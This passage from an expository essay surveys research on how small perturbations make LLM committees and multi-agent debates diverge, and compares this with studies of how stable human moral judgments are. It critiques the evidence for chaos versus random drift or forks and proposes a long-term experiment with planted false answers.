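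Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents, each run by a language model. They wrote 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, with three options per scenario. Each committee discussed one scenario for 20 rounds and then made a final choice. In each round, every agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's positions and the 15 most recent arguments. The agent then wrote an argument and gave numbers for how strongly it favoured each option.

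They ran these committees on their own hardware, where they removed all randomness and varied the wording of the scenario. They also ran them on commercial models, whose hardware they could not control, so there they kept the wording the same and measured how far repeated runs drifted apart.

### Identical reruns and different wordings

In the first setting, all five agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Exact reruns produced identical discussions through all 20 rounds.

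Shimao and colleagues then ran each scenario in 20 versions: the original, ten AI-generated rephrasings, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. In nearly all the scenarios, the committees' preferences diverged over the rounds, and the versions often led to different final choices. In one health scenario, rephrasing alone and reformatting alone each had this effect.

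Their measure of fragility is 1 minus the share of versions that led to the most common choice. For example, if the most common choice won in 8 of the 20 versions, fragility is 0.6. With three options, fragility can't exceed 0.65, because one option must win in at least 7 of the 20 versions. Fragility was highest in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on discussion, since rewording changed some decisions even when each agent judged the scenario once, without reading the others' arguments. Fragility was often lower in these single judgments than after a full discussion, most clearly for health, income and climate. Interaction may not explain the difference, though, because agents who judge only once also write less. A single model that reconsidered its own arguments for 20 rounds might drift just as far.

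The reruns were identical and only the wording varied, so noise and hidden differences can't explain the results. To decide between the two remaining explanations, amplification and forks, we need to know whether the gap between two runs grows steadily or in one jump.

### Identical runs that differ

In the second setting, the five agents either all used the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini or each used a different model, drawn from several companies. Even at temperature 0, runs with the same wording came out differently. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, describe a likely source of these differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total, and this order can vary between chips and runs. A computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still have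 100. If it added the two 0.4s first and then added 100, it would get 101.

To measure how far apart two runs are, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each run. This gives three shares that add up to 1. The distance between two runs with shares a and b is

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)²)

A committee that divides its support 50%, 30% and 20% is about 0.14 away from one that divides it 40%, 40% and 20%. The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41, between two committees that each give all their support to a different option. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs at round t, and 20 runs make 190 pairs. The "Lyapunov-style" index of divergence is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20.

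Dividing ln 2 by the slope gives the number of rounds the average distance would take to double. The table shows the results for the health scenario. "Roles" means the agents had instructions to act as chair or to look after welfare, rights, equity or security.

| Committee | Slope per round | Rounds to double | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 | 1.5 times |
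| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 | 2.4 times |

This is slow compared with Ines's weight for strangers, where the gap doubled at every step on average. In the first row, the discussion ends long before the distance doubles. Assigning roles and mixing models each raised the slope, but committees with both diverged less than mixed committees without roles. When Shimao and colleagues removed one role at a time, removing the chair lowered the slope most.

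Shortening the agents' memory also reduced the slope. With five agents, a memory of 15 arguments covers the last three rounds. Cutting it to three arguments reduced the slope in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one did so in both scenarios tested. This suggests that agents carry differences forward by reusing earlier arguments. But these tests used commercial models, so they show how memory affects the spread of noise, not of a difference in wording.

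An experimenter who tests the effect of a small change on such a model has to subtract the differences that would have appeared anyway. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) did this with a single model that repeatedly continued its own output for 30 steps, and grouped the final texts by similarity. Without any change, two runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because the model picked tokens partly at random. Inserting 400 tokens of text into one of the two runs raised this rate to about 67%, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points.

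His results also depended on how much of the history was available. With only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of the runs that received a 400-token insertion left their original group and were still outside it at the end. With the full history, about half did, and the share rose to between 75% and 80% for 1,500-token insertions.

### What a positive slope leaves open

A positive slope in these experiments means only that the average distance was larger in later rounds than in earlier ones. It does not establish that gaps grew exponentially, as a positive Lyapunov exponent would.

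Suppose that nothing multiplies and the gap between two runs is a random walk, which typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Then ln D(t) is a constant plus ½ ln t. If we fit a straight line to this curve at rounds 3 to 20, whose average is 11.5, its slope is

½ × Σ(t − 11.5) ln t / Σ(t − 11.5)² = ½ × 49.3/484.5 ≈ 0.051

Two of the four slopes in the table, 0.0519 and 0.0541, are almost the same as this. If two runs instead drift apart at a constant speed, the gap grows in proportion to t, the factor of ½ disappears, and the slope is 0.102, which is steeper than any in the table. All four slopes are therefore compatible with growth much slower than exponential.

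Fitting the early and late rounds separately would help distinguish exponential growth from a random walk. A random walk gives a slope in log distance of 0.084 over rounds 3 to 10 and 0.033 over rounds 11 to 20, while exponential growth gives the same slope in both. A constant slope would therefore count against a random walk, but a falling slope would be harder to interpret because exponential growth also slows as the distance approaches its maximum.

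The same doubt applies to the reworded scenarios, even though they involved no randomness. Two committees given different wordings produce different arguments in every round, and the effects of these arguments may add up like the steps of a random walk rather than multiply.

Averaging over pairs can also hide jumps. Suppose 20 runs are all 0.05 apart, and one of them jumps to a distance of 0.5 from the rest. This affects 19 of the 190 pairs and raises the average distance to 0.095. If three more runs follow it one at a time, the average rises to 0.135, 0.171 and 0.202. The curve looks smooth, although no two runs drew apart gradually.

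Measuring the distance between committees' average preferences also loses information about individual agents. If two agents swap opinions, the average stays the same, so two committees can be at distance zero even though their members hold different views and go on to say different things.

The rewordings seem minor to a human reader, but mathematically they aren't arbitrarily small. A scenario can't change by less than one token, and a rephrasing changes many. Shimao and colleagues call their slopes "operational instability indices" and say that these don't prove chaos in the strict mathematical sense. They also don't claim that all committees of language models are unstable.

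### Near-tied words

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the moment when a discussion changes course. They used the same small model, again without randomness, and a scenario about how to pay for universal health coverage.

A language model computes its token scores from a long list of numbers called its *hidden state*. The hidden state can vary almost continuously, but the choice of token is discrete. A small change in the hidden state can change which token wins when the top two are nearly tied, but not when the top token has a large lead. If the token changes, the model continues from a different text, which the other agents later read.

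To test this, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai chose tokens with small and large leads from the start of several turns. They displaced the hidden state once, in one of the model's last layers, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. This happened in 604 of 5,120 trials at near-tied tokens and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a clear lead. Pushing the hidden state in the direction that most reduced the lead changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the opposite push.

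The displacements were not all small. Their totals with and without the largest displacements allow us to separate the results by size:

| Displacement, as a share of the hidden state's size | Text changed at near-tied tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,840 (4%) |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| 1.0 | 334 of 640 (52%) |

More than half of the changes came from displacements as large as the hidden state. The larger displacements are described as stress tests, with no claim that such disturbances occur in normal use. Even the largest displacements changed nothing at tokens with a clear lead.

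The text also changed more often at near-tied tokens than at clear ones when only tokens that carry content, such as words and numbers, were chosen. In five other policy scenarios, it changed in 542 of 3,640 trials at near-tied tokens and in 3 of 1,820 at clear ones. For a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), less than half as many as the main model, the counts were 53 of 308 and 0 of 154.

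They then followed 15 of the changed turns to the end of the discussion. The later text stayed different in all 15, but only four changed any agent's stated preferences or the decision, and three of those four changed the decision. In the other eleven, the committee expressed the same preferences in different words. The cases were not a random sample, so 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token alters a decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai point out that the results do not show that a committee magnifies the effect of a changed token more than a single model would.

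At each near-tie, a small difference can change which option the model picks. Tomas has only one tipping point, but a language model reaches new near-ties as it continues, so a difference that lasts long enough is likely to change the outcome of one of them. A process with enough near-ties along every path can therefore separate nearly all pairs of starting points, even if it never multiplies small gaps.

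### The wait for the first different token

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked at what happens before the first token changes. They used a single 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before it answers. The prompts asked for long answers on subjects such as interstellar travel and how childhood shapes personality. Before each run, they slightly altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, then let the model write at temperature 0.

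At first, two such runs produce the same text and differ only in their hidden states, where the difference may shrink for a while. Then one token comes out differently, the runs continue from different texts, and the distance between their hidden states jumps to about its maximum. Roughly 90% of pairs followed this pattern. An exponential curve fitted the growth in distance poorly.

Jaca and colleagues therefore also use the *time to first divergence*, the number of tokens until two runs first differ. A shorter time means greater sensitivity. Calculating it doesn't require a distance measure, because it depends only on the length of the texts' shared beginning, which is also how we defined closeness for binary sequences. For a committee, one could count the rounds until two runs first favour different options.

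The time to first divergence could also show whether differences grow before they appear in the text. Suppose a disturbance of a certain size takes about 100 tokens to change the text. If hidden differences stay the same size, the text changes only when two candidate tokens are so nearly tied that the disturbance reverses their order. A disturbance one tenth as large can reverse only about one tenth as many near-ties, so it should take about 1,000 tokens. If hidden differences instead double every 20 tokens, the smaller disturbance needs only about 66 more tokens than the larger one, the time it takes to grow tenfold. Jaca and colleagues varied the disturbance only between 0.00025 and 0.0005, too narrow a range for this test.

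They interpret their results as signs of chaos, citing other evidence such as irregular patterns in how the hidden states return to earlier regions. They acknowledge that the jumps prevent a reliable estimate of a Lyapunov exponent. The jumps alone would also fit a process in which hidden differences don't grow but cause a jump when a near-tie occurs.

The separation looked much more gradual when measured by the meanings of whole sentences instead of the hidden states at single tokens. The committees' average preferences are an even coarser measure, so the distance between committees could rise smoothly even if the underlying text changes suddenly.

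Memory also mattered here, but a longer memory did not always make the runs more likely to separate. Jaca and colleagues limited how many earlier tokens the model could use at each step. With very few, the runs separated almost at once. With an intermediate number, they never separated, because the model produced enough identical text to push the altered prompt out of its memory before any token changed. The two runs were then in the same state and had to continue identically. With a long memory, the altered prompt remained available and the runs eventually separated. The committees' shorter memories may have helped for a similar reason, since agents couldn't repeat differences from old arguments they could no longer see.

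A computer can't represent arbitrarily small changes. In the experiments by Jaca and colleagues, rounding hid any disturbance much smaller than the ones they used. Islam and colleagues used more precise arithmetic and increased a disturbance in extremely small steps. Most steps left the model's final hidden state unchanged, but a few made it jump.

They also altered the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were nearly tied, then tried a fine grid of tiny changes around that point. Neighbouring points on the grid gave different tokens about 16% of the time, and the two outcomes formed about 800 separate patches. Unlike in Tomas's case, which has a single tipping point, rounding errors break up the border between the two outcomes so much that a forecaster would need almost every digit of the input to predict the token.

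### Does discussion make it worse?

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a prompt has a larger effect when models interact with each other. They used ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompts described the same strategic character in different formats. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with a plain description and 23% with a more descriptive one, a difference of 75 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programmed strategies, the same change of format shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average.

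Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reacted more strongly, by 46 and 29 points, when they played copies of themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 reacted less strongly, by 9 points, so interaction doesn't always amplify a model's reaction.

Even for the other three models, some of the increase may have a simpler cause, because the change affected both players instead of one, since the two copies had matching descriptions. The game also tends to reward players for sharing a habit. Once one player betrays, the other has a reason to do the same, so a small early difference could tip a pair from lasting cooperation into lasting betrayal, which would again be a fork.

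*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for pairs of models at temperature 0. Letting the players exchange messages removed all the measured instability in Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. In Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which were stable in most versions of the game, messages sharply increased instability when the instructions had a "social" framing. Qwen 2.5 7B is also the model whose committees diverged after a change of wording, so the effect of discussion seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

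### Debates about right and wrong

None of these experiments asked about morality directly, although questions about health care or immigration involve moral judgments. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models chose from five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault, that nobody was, and that more information was needed. Two models gave verdicts with reasons, read each other's answers and gave new verdicts, stopping when they agreed or after four rounds.

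In most cases the models agreed at once. When they didn't, the outcome depended heavily on which model was less likely to change its verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models changed theirs in between 28% and 41% of their debates. A small change that affected only the first verdict of GPT-4.1's partner would often disappear, because the partner would switch to GPT-4.1's verdict anyway. A change in GPT-4.1's own verdict would usually last, but neither pattern is chaotic.

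Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the values the models appealed to, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. Another model labeled each answer with up to five values from a list of 48. The similarity between two answers is the number of values they share divided by the number that appear in either. Similarity rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, and by 6% to 17% in those that never reached agreement.

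This result concerns two participants in one debate, so it is not evidence against sensitive dependence. Two runs of the same debate could each end in complete agreement on opposite verdicts. The measure is also too noisy to detect small differences in values. When the labelling model processed the same answers again with different settings, its two sets of labels had an average similarity of only 0.64.

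The order of speaking also affected the verdicts. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to conform to verdicts they had already read, which is why GPT-4.1 appears resistant to changing its verdicts only when both models answer at the same time. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) give a cruder example of order dependence in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*. They asked GPT-2, an old and very small model, four questions about hurting people and one about whether vaccines are bad. When the vaccine question came last, the model agreed that hurting people was fun. When it came first, the model answered each later question with one "Yes" followed by a string of "No"s. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so this behavior is closer to repetition than to reflection. Reversing the order of five questions is also a large change, whereas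 sensitive dependence concerns small ones.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much a single judgment shifts when a morally relevant detail changes, such as when hostages are members of the decision-maker's family instead of strangers. Most such changes made a model between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule, and a survey of 132 people found average shifts of 8 to 12 points. These shifts are moderate, and many people would think the details ought to matter. The study put each dilemma to every model 60 times, in different formats and with the options in different orders, and averaged the answers. This removes the effects of wording that a test for sensitive dependence would need to measure. Each answer also stood alone, so no difference could grow over rounds.

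A direct test on moral questions would combine these designs. It would change one word of a dilemma without changing its meaning, run the debate on both versions without randomness, and count the rounds until the two verdicts first differ. Comparing the result with that of a single model that reconsiders its own answers for the same number of rounds would show whether debate adds anything.

### From models to people

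If a person's moral verdicts depend on degrees of conviction, as Hana's yes-or-no record depended on her exact taste, two versions of that person could diverge as the texts did. They could give the same verdicts for years despite a hidden difference in conviction, until they answered one close question differently and that answer affected how they thought about later ones.

The committees differ from this in that only text passes from one agent to the next, so a hidden difference that changes no token disappears at the end of the turn. Small differences in Hana's taste also disappeared when she could buy only whole tickets. People who reflect mainly by exchanging written verdicts might lose small differences in the same way. Someone who thinks a question over alone is more like the single model, whose hidden state preserves the difference as it writes one long answer.

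But the comparison is weaker for values than for decisions. A committee that recommends a different health policy has made one different choice, and its models' parameters haven't changed. Its next discussion starts afresh unless somebody supplies the transcript of the last one. A person who changes their mind about what they owe to strangers takes the new view into later decisions. One could look for something similar in committees by keeping each one's transcript, asking it about related cases it hadn't discussed, and checking whether committees that had diverged on the first case also disagreed about the others.

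## Human moral opinion, retested and run in parallel groups

Asking people the same moral question twice shows how much their answers vary when nobody tries to change them. It is the closest human equivalent to restarting a language model from exactly the same text, though by the second time the person has slept, may be in a different mood and may remember the first answer.

### The same dilemmas a week later

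Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, most of them British, about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise. After another week, 241 of them rated the dilemmas a third time.

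Between the first two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not small slips around the middle of the scale. Between the second and third sessions, 43% of ratings changed and 12% crossed the midpoint. The reversals were spread across many participants. In the first week, 54% of them reversed at least one of their six verdicts, and most of those reversed only one or two.

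Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas like these with two general moral questionnaires and found all three about equally stable, even though the dilemmas are designed to be hard.

Disagreement is evidence of amplification only if it exceeds this baseline. Vera and Paul agreed on all 100 questions and three years later disagreed on 30. Suppose they have the same moral tendencies, and their answers are as unstable as those in the study. Comparing Vera with Paul is then like comparing Vera with herself a week later. They should disagree on about 14 questions whenever they are asked, even though nothing is driving them apart. This instability could therefore account for nearly half of their 30 disagreements, and their perfect agreement at the start would have been due to chance.

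Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that people changed their ratings because they had reconsidered the dilemmas. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these participants made less than a fifth of the reversals. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness hardly predicted who would change. People who had reversed a verdict in the first week had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the second, which the researchers took as evidence that the changes did not generally persist.

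That last inference goes a little too far. If we combine the odds with the overall rates, about a third of the people who had reversed a verdict went back on it, while about 9% of the others reversed theirs for the first time. So about two thirds of the reversals were still in place a week later. These figures are rough because they ignore the study's adjustments for differences between people and between dilemmas. If people had tossed a coin on 28% of the dilemmas and never changed their verdicts on the rest, 14% of verdicts would also have reversed each week, but half of the reversals would have been undone the week after.

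We would look for growth by comparing the first session with the third. If the reversals were coin tossing, 14% of verdicts would differ, the same as after one week. If every reversal were a lasting change, unrelated to earlier ones, about 23% would differ. The rough calculation above implies about 17%, which anyone can check against the study's public data. Even 23% would show only that changes add up, not that they multiply, and three sessions are too few to tell the difference.

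### When one case affects the next

Unlike a retest, an experiment on order effects makes a deliberate change and measures the result. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral puzzles to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which puzzle came first. One pair was the trolley cases Nora considered, pushing a man off a bridge and diverting the trolley with a switch. People who read about the bridge first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order mainly affected verdicts on the switch, and it affected philosophers about as much as the other two groups.

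Participants then judged some general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This doctrine justifies treating the bridge and the switch differently, and philosophers who had read about the bridge first were less likely to accept the doctrine. This is one way a small accidental difference, such as which case came first, could spread from a verdict to a principle and then to many other cases.

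The evidence for the second step is patchy, though. The order of the cases affected philosophers' acceptance of two of the three principles tested, but among the other participants it affected acceptance of only the remaining one. The experiment also didn't test whether people who accepted the doctrine later judged new cases by it, or still accepted it the next day.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes a later experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Fifteen seconds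 is not much reflection, so the experiment provides little evidence about what months of it would do.

These experiments compare groups, and a group average doesn't show which individuals would have answered differently in the other order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't by themselves measure how much the wording or order of a question affects people's judgments, and they instead tested the same people under more than one version. A shift in the average also isn't evidence of sensitive dependence, because it means that the order pushed people in a predictable direction. When Hana's rule scrambled the effect of a small change, the averages of the two groups stayed the same. Swapping two cases, like swapping two of Ruth's lectures, is also not a tiny change.

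### Answers people never gave

Reversing a single commitment would be closer to the tests on networks and on the model of reflective equilibrium. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to do something like this. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements on a clipboard. When participants folded the first page over the back, a slip of paper came off the page and stuck to the clipboard, uncovering two statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

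The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants noticed only about half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. Even when the original rating was at the end of the scale, participants missed almost a third of the reversals. But Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of the session, so they couldn't test whether the new views lasted.

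*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants marked their agreement with twelve political statements on a line that we can treat as 100 mm long. A tablet then showed them four of their answers for review, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read the answers out, while the rest also gave reasons for them. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The table shows how many answers were then on the opposite side from the original one.

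| Answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Moved, but the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not moved | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The answers that the tablet did not alter crossed the midpoint about as often as the verdicts in the retest study. The altered answers that participants accepted crossed it far more often, but this comparison overstates the effect of the alteration. Participants more readily accepted a false answer when their original opinion was weak, and weak opinions probably change more often anyway.

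A fairer comparison includes the answers that participants corrected, because the answers the tablet moved were chosen at random. The tablet moved them by about 50 mm on average. With corrected answers included, this false feedback shifted ratings by about 13 mm after a few minutes and 5 mm after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 mm and then 7 mm in the second. The difference shrank within minutes and kept shrinking over the week without disappearing, whereas sensitive dependence would have made it grow.

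Giving reasons made the effect larger. Adding up the coefficients from the combined analysis of both experiments, we get these average shifts for accepted answers:

| What participants did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer out | 20 mm | 11 mm |
| Also gave reasons for it | 30 mm | 20 mm |

Moral reflection consists largely of giving reasons, and people can apparently argue themselves into a view they hold only by accident. If they kept explaining it week after week, the shift might grow instead of fading. But each participant explained the false answer only once, and those who talked for longer did not shift significantly more.

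A reversed commitment can also fade while its effects on other commitments grow. Strandberg and colleagues found no general shift in the answers they had not altered. This is a weak test of whether changes spread, because the statements covered separate questions about education and the environment. A new opinion on who should run Swedish schools gives people little reason to change their minds about pollution.

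### Parties that end up on opposite sides

Differences between people may grow more easily when they can see what others think. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten separate groups, which they called worlds. Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. The researchers had used a pretest to choose issues on which people had few settled opinions.

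In eight of the worlds, participants saw each statement in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the parties were tied. In the other two worlds, every statement was purple. The gap between the parties averaged 21 to 29 percentage points in the worlds with party colours and about 10 in the other two.

On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats agreed more often than Republicans in at least one world and less often in at least one other. In one world, a majority of Democrats supported a statement about students' character and a majority of Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the majorities were reversed. For a randomly chosen issue and two randomly chosen worlds from the eight with colours, the chance that the parties had swapped sides was 49%, close to the 50% expected if the sides in each world were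 random.

The first few people to answer had a lasting influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten participants predicted the gap among everyone who came later, with a correlation of 0.67. The opinions of people who saw no colours predicted it less well. (The paper gives this correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.)

A simplified model shows why. Suppose the first answer turns a statement blue, and call this a lead of one. Each newcomer then widens the lead by one with probability 0.62 and narrows it by one otherwise. The figure of 0.62 is the share of answers that matched the participant's party in the worlds with colours. The probability that a lead of L ever disappears is

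(0.38/0.62)^L

The probability that the lead disappears is 61% for a lead of one, 9% for a lead of five and 0.7% for a lead of ten. If it disappears, the statement turns purple and either side is equally likely to take over. The side that leads after the first answer therefore wins with probability 1 − 0.61/2, or 69%. If the first answer had gone the other way, that side's probability of winning would have been 31%.

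So one early answer can matter a great deal, but only near a tie. Once the lead is ten, reversing one earlier answer cuts it to eight and lowers the leader's chance of winning from 99.6% to 99.0%. This process forks like Tomas's, but it starts exactly at the tipping point and its direction is random.

The display contributes to this because it showed only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few dissenters could not weaken the signal. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic, since people usually know which party supports a policy but not by what margin. In an earlier experiment on music downloads, each download moved a song a little way up the charts, and a reanalysis found that the groups were slowly converging on the songs people liked when they were not influenced by others. Macy and colleagues found no convergence when they compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants,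 though they can't rule it out over a longer run.

The effect was weaker in a second experiment, with 2,310 people. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. Many predicted against the colours. The later answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with the first ten, but 0.69 with the opinions of people who saw no colours. Macy and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks drew attention to the content of the statements. If so, accidents affect the outcome less when people think about what they are agreeing with.

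Neither experiment can separate sensitivity to a minimal change from the effect of who happened to answer first. Each world contained different people, so if the parties took opposite sides in two worlds, a single early answer may have been the cause, but all the other answers also came from different people. The order of arrival acts like Ruth's lecture timetable, an outside influence that differs from world to world. To isolate the effect of one answer, the experimenters would have to bring back the same people in the same order with no memory of the first run.

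They could, however, plant the first answer, using a coin toss for each issue in each world to decide whether the first participant saw red or blue. Eight worlds and 20 issues give 160 trials, enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 69% and 31%. This would show how the planted answer changes the probability of an outcome, but not what would have happened in any particular world with the other colour.

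It also wouldn't show how anyone's values develop. Each participant answered each question once, so only the state of the group changed over time. A world could be unpredictable even if every member had stable moral principles and followed their party on everything else.

### An experiment with a planted difference

A more direct test would follow individuals, combining the retest with false feedback. It could start with 1,500 people answering 40 moral questions on a 100 mm line, twice, a week apart. About ten of the questions should concern closely related issues, such as the treatment of animals, so that a change has somewhere to spread. The experimenters would then sort participants into sets of five with answers as similar as possible and draw lots to send one member of each set to each of five groups:

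- The first group reviews nothing, and its later answers measure ordinary instability.
- The second reviews its true answer to one of the animal questions and gives reasons for it, because explaining a view may change it.
- The other three do the same with an answer that the experimenters have moved by 10, 20 or 40 mm.

All five groups would answer the 40 questions again after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks. Each time, participants in every group except the first would also give reasons for their current answer to the reviewed question. By contrast, surveys used to teach AI systems what people value almost always question people only once, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. The format must also stay the same throughout, because which of two acts people judge more moral can depend on how the researcher asks, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies with 719 participants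 in *Moral preference reversals*.

If the planted difference behaves as it did in the Swedish experiments, it will shrink in all three groups. If it multiplies, the groups should follow the same curve at different times. For example, if gaps double every four weeks, the 10 mm group should show the gap that the 20 mm group showed four weeks earlier. A fork would produce a lasting change only in people whose original answers were close to a threshold.

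People's ratings ordinarily change from week to week, which limits what the experiment can detect. In the retest study, the typical change over a week, counting unchanged ratings as zero, was about 1.6 points on a scale with a range of six, which corresponds to 27 mm here. With 300 people per group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 2.2 mm, so the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 6 mm. People absorb only part of a false answer, so the 10 mm group would probably look no different from the controls at first and would stand out only if the difference grew. Detecting a difference of 1 mm would take more than 11,000 people per group, so no realistic study could test arbitrarily small changes.

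The experimenters should also count how many of the other 39 answers have crossed the midpoint in either direction since the start. Ordinary instability would produce five or six crossings per person. If the planted difference spread to one more question on average, 300 people per group should be enough to show it, even if half of them moved one way and half the other.

If everyone's moral views were already thoroughly chaotic, comparing the groups would not reveal it, because people with and without a planted difference would end up equally scattered. But the untreated group's answers would drift further and further from where they began, and the share on the opposite side would climb from 14% towards one half. The experimenters would then have to work out whether noise or amplification caused the drift.

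Strandberg and colleagues told their participants about the trick after a week. Leaving someone with a planted moral view for four months is harder to justify, so the question should be minor, such as whether it is wrong to keep a goldfish in a bowl. A short argument could replace the false answer, but its size would be harder to grade. People also drop out or stop paying attention. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and had usable answers from 241 after three sessions, so a study that needs 1,500 people after seven sessions would probably have to recruit well over 3,000.
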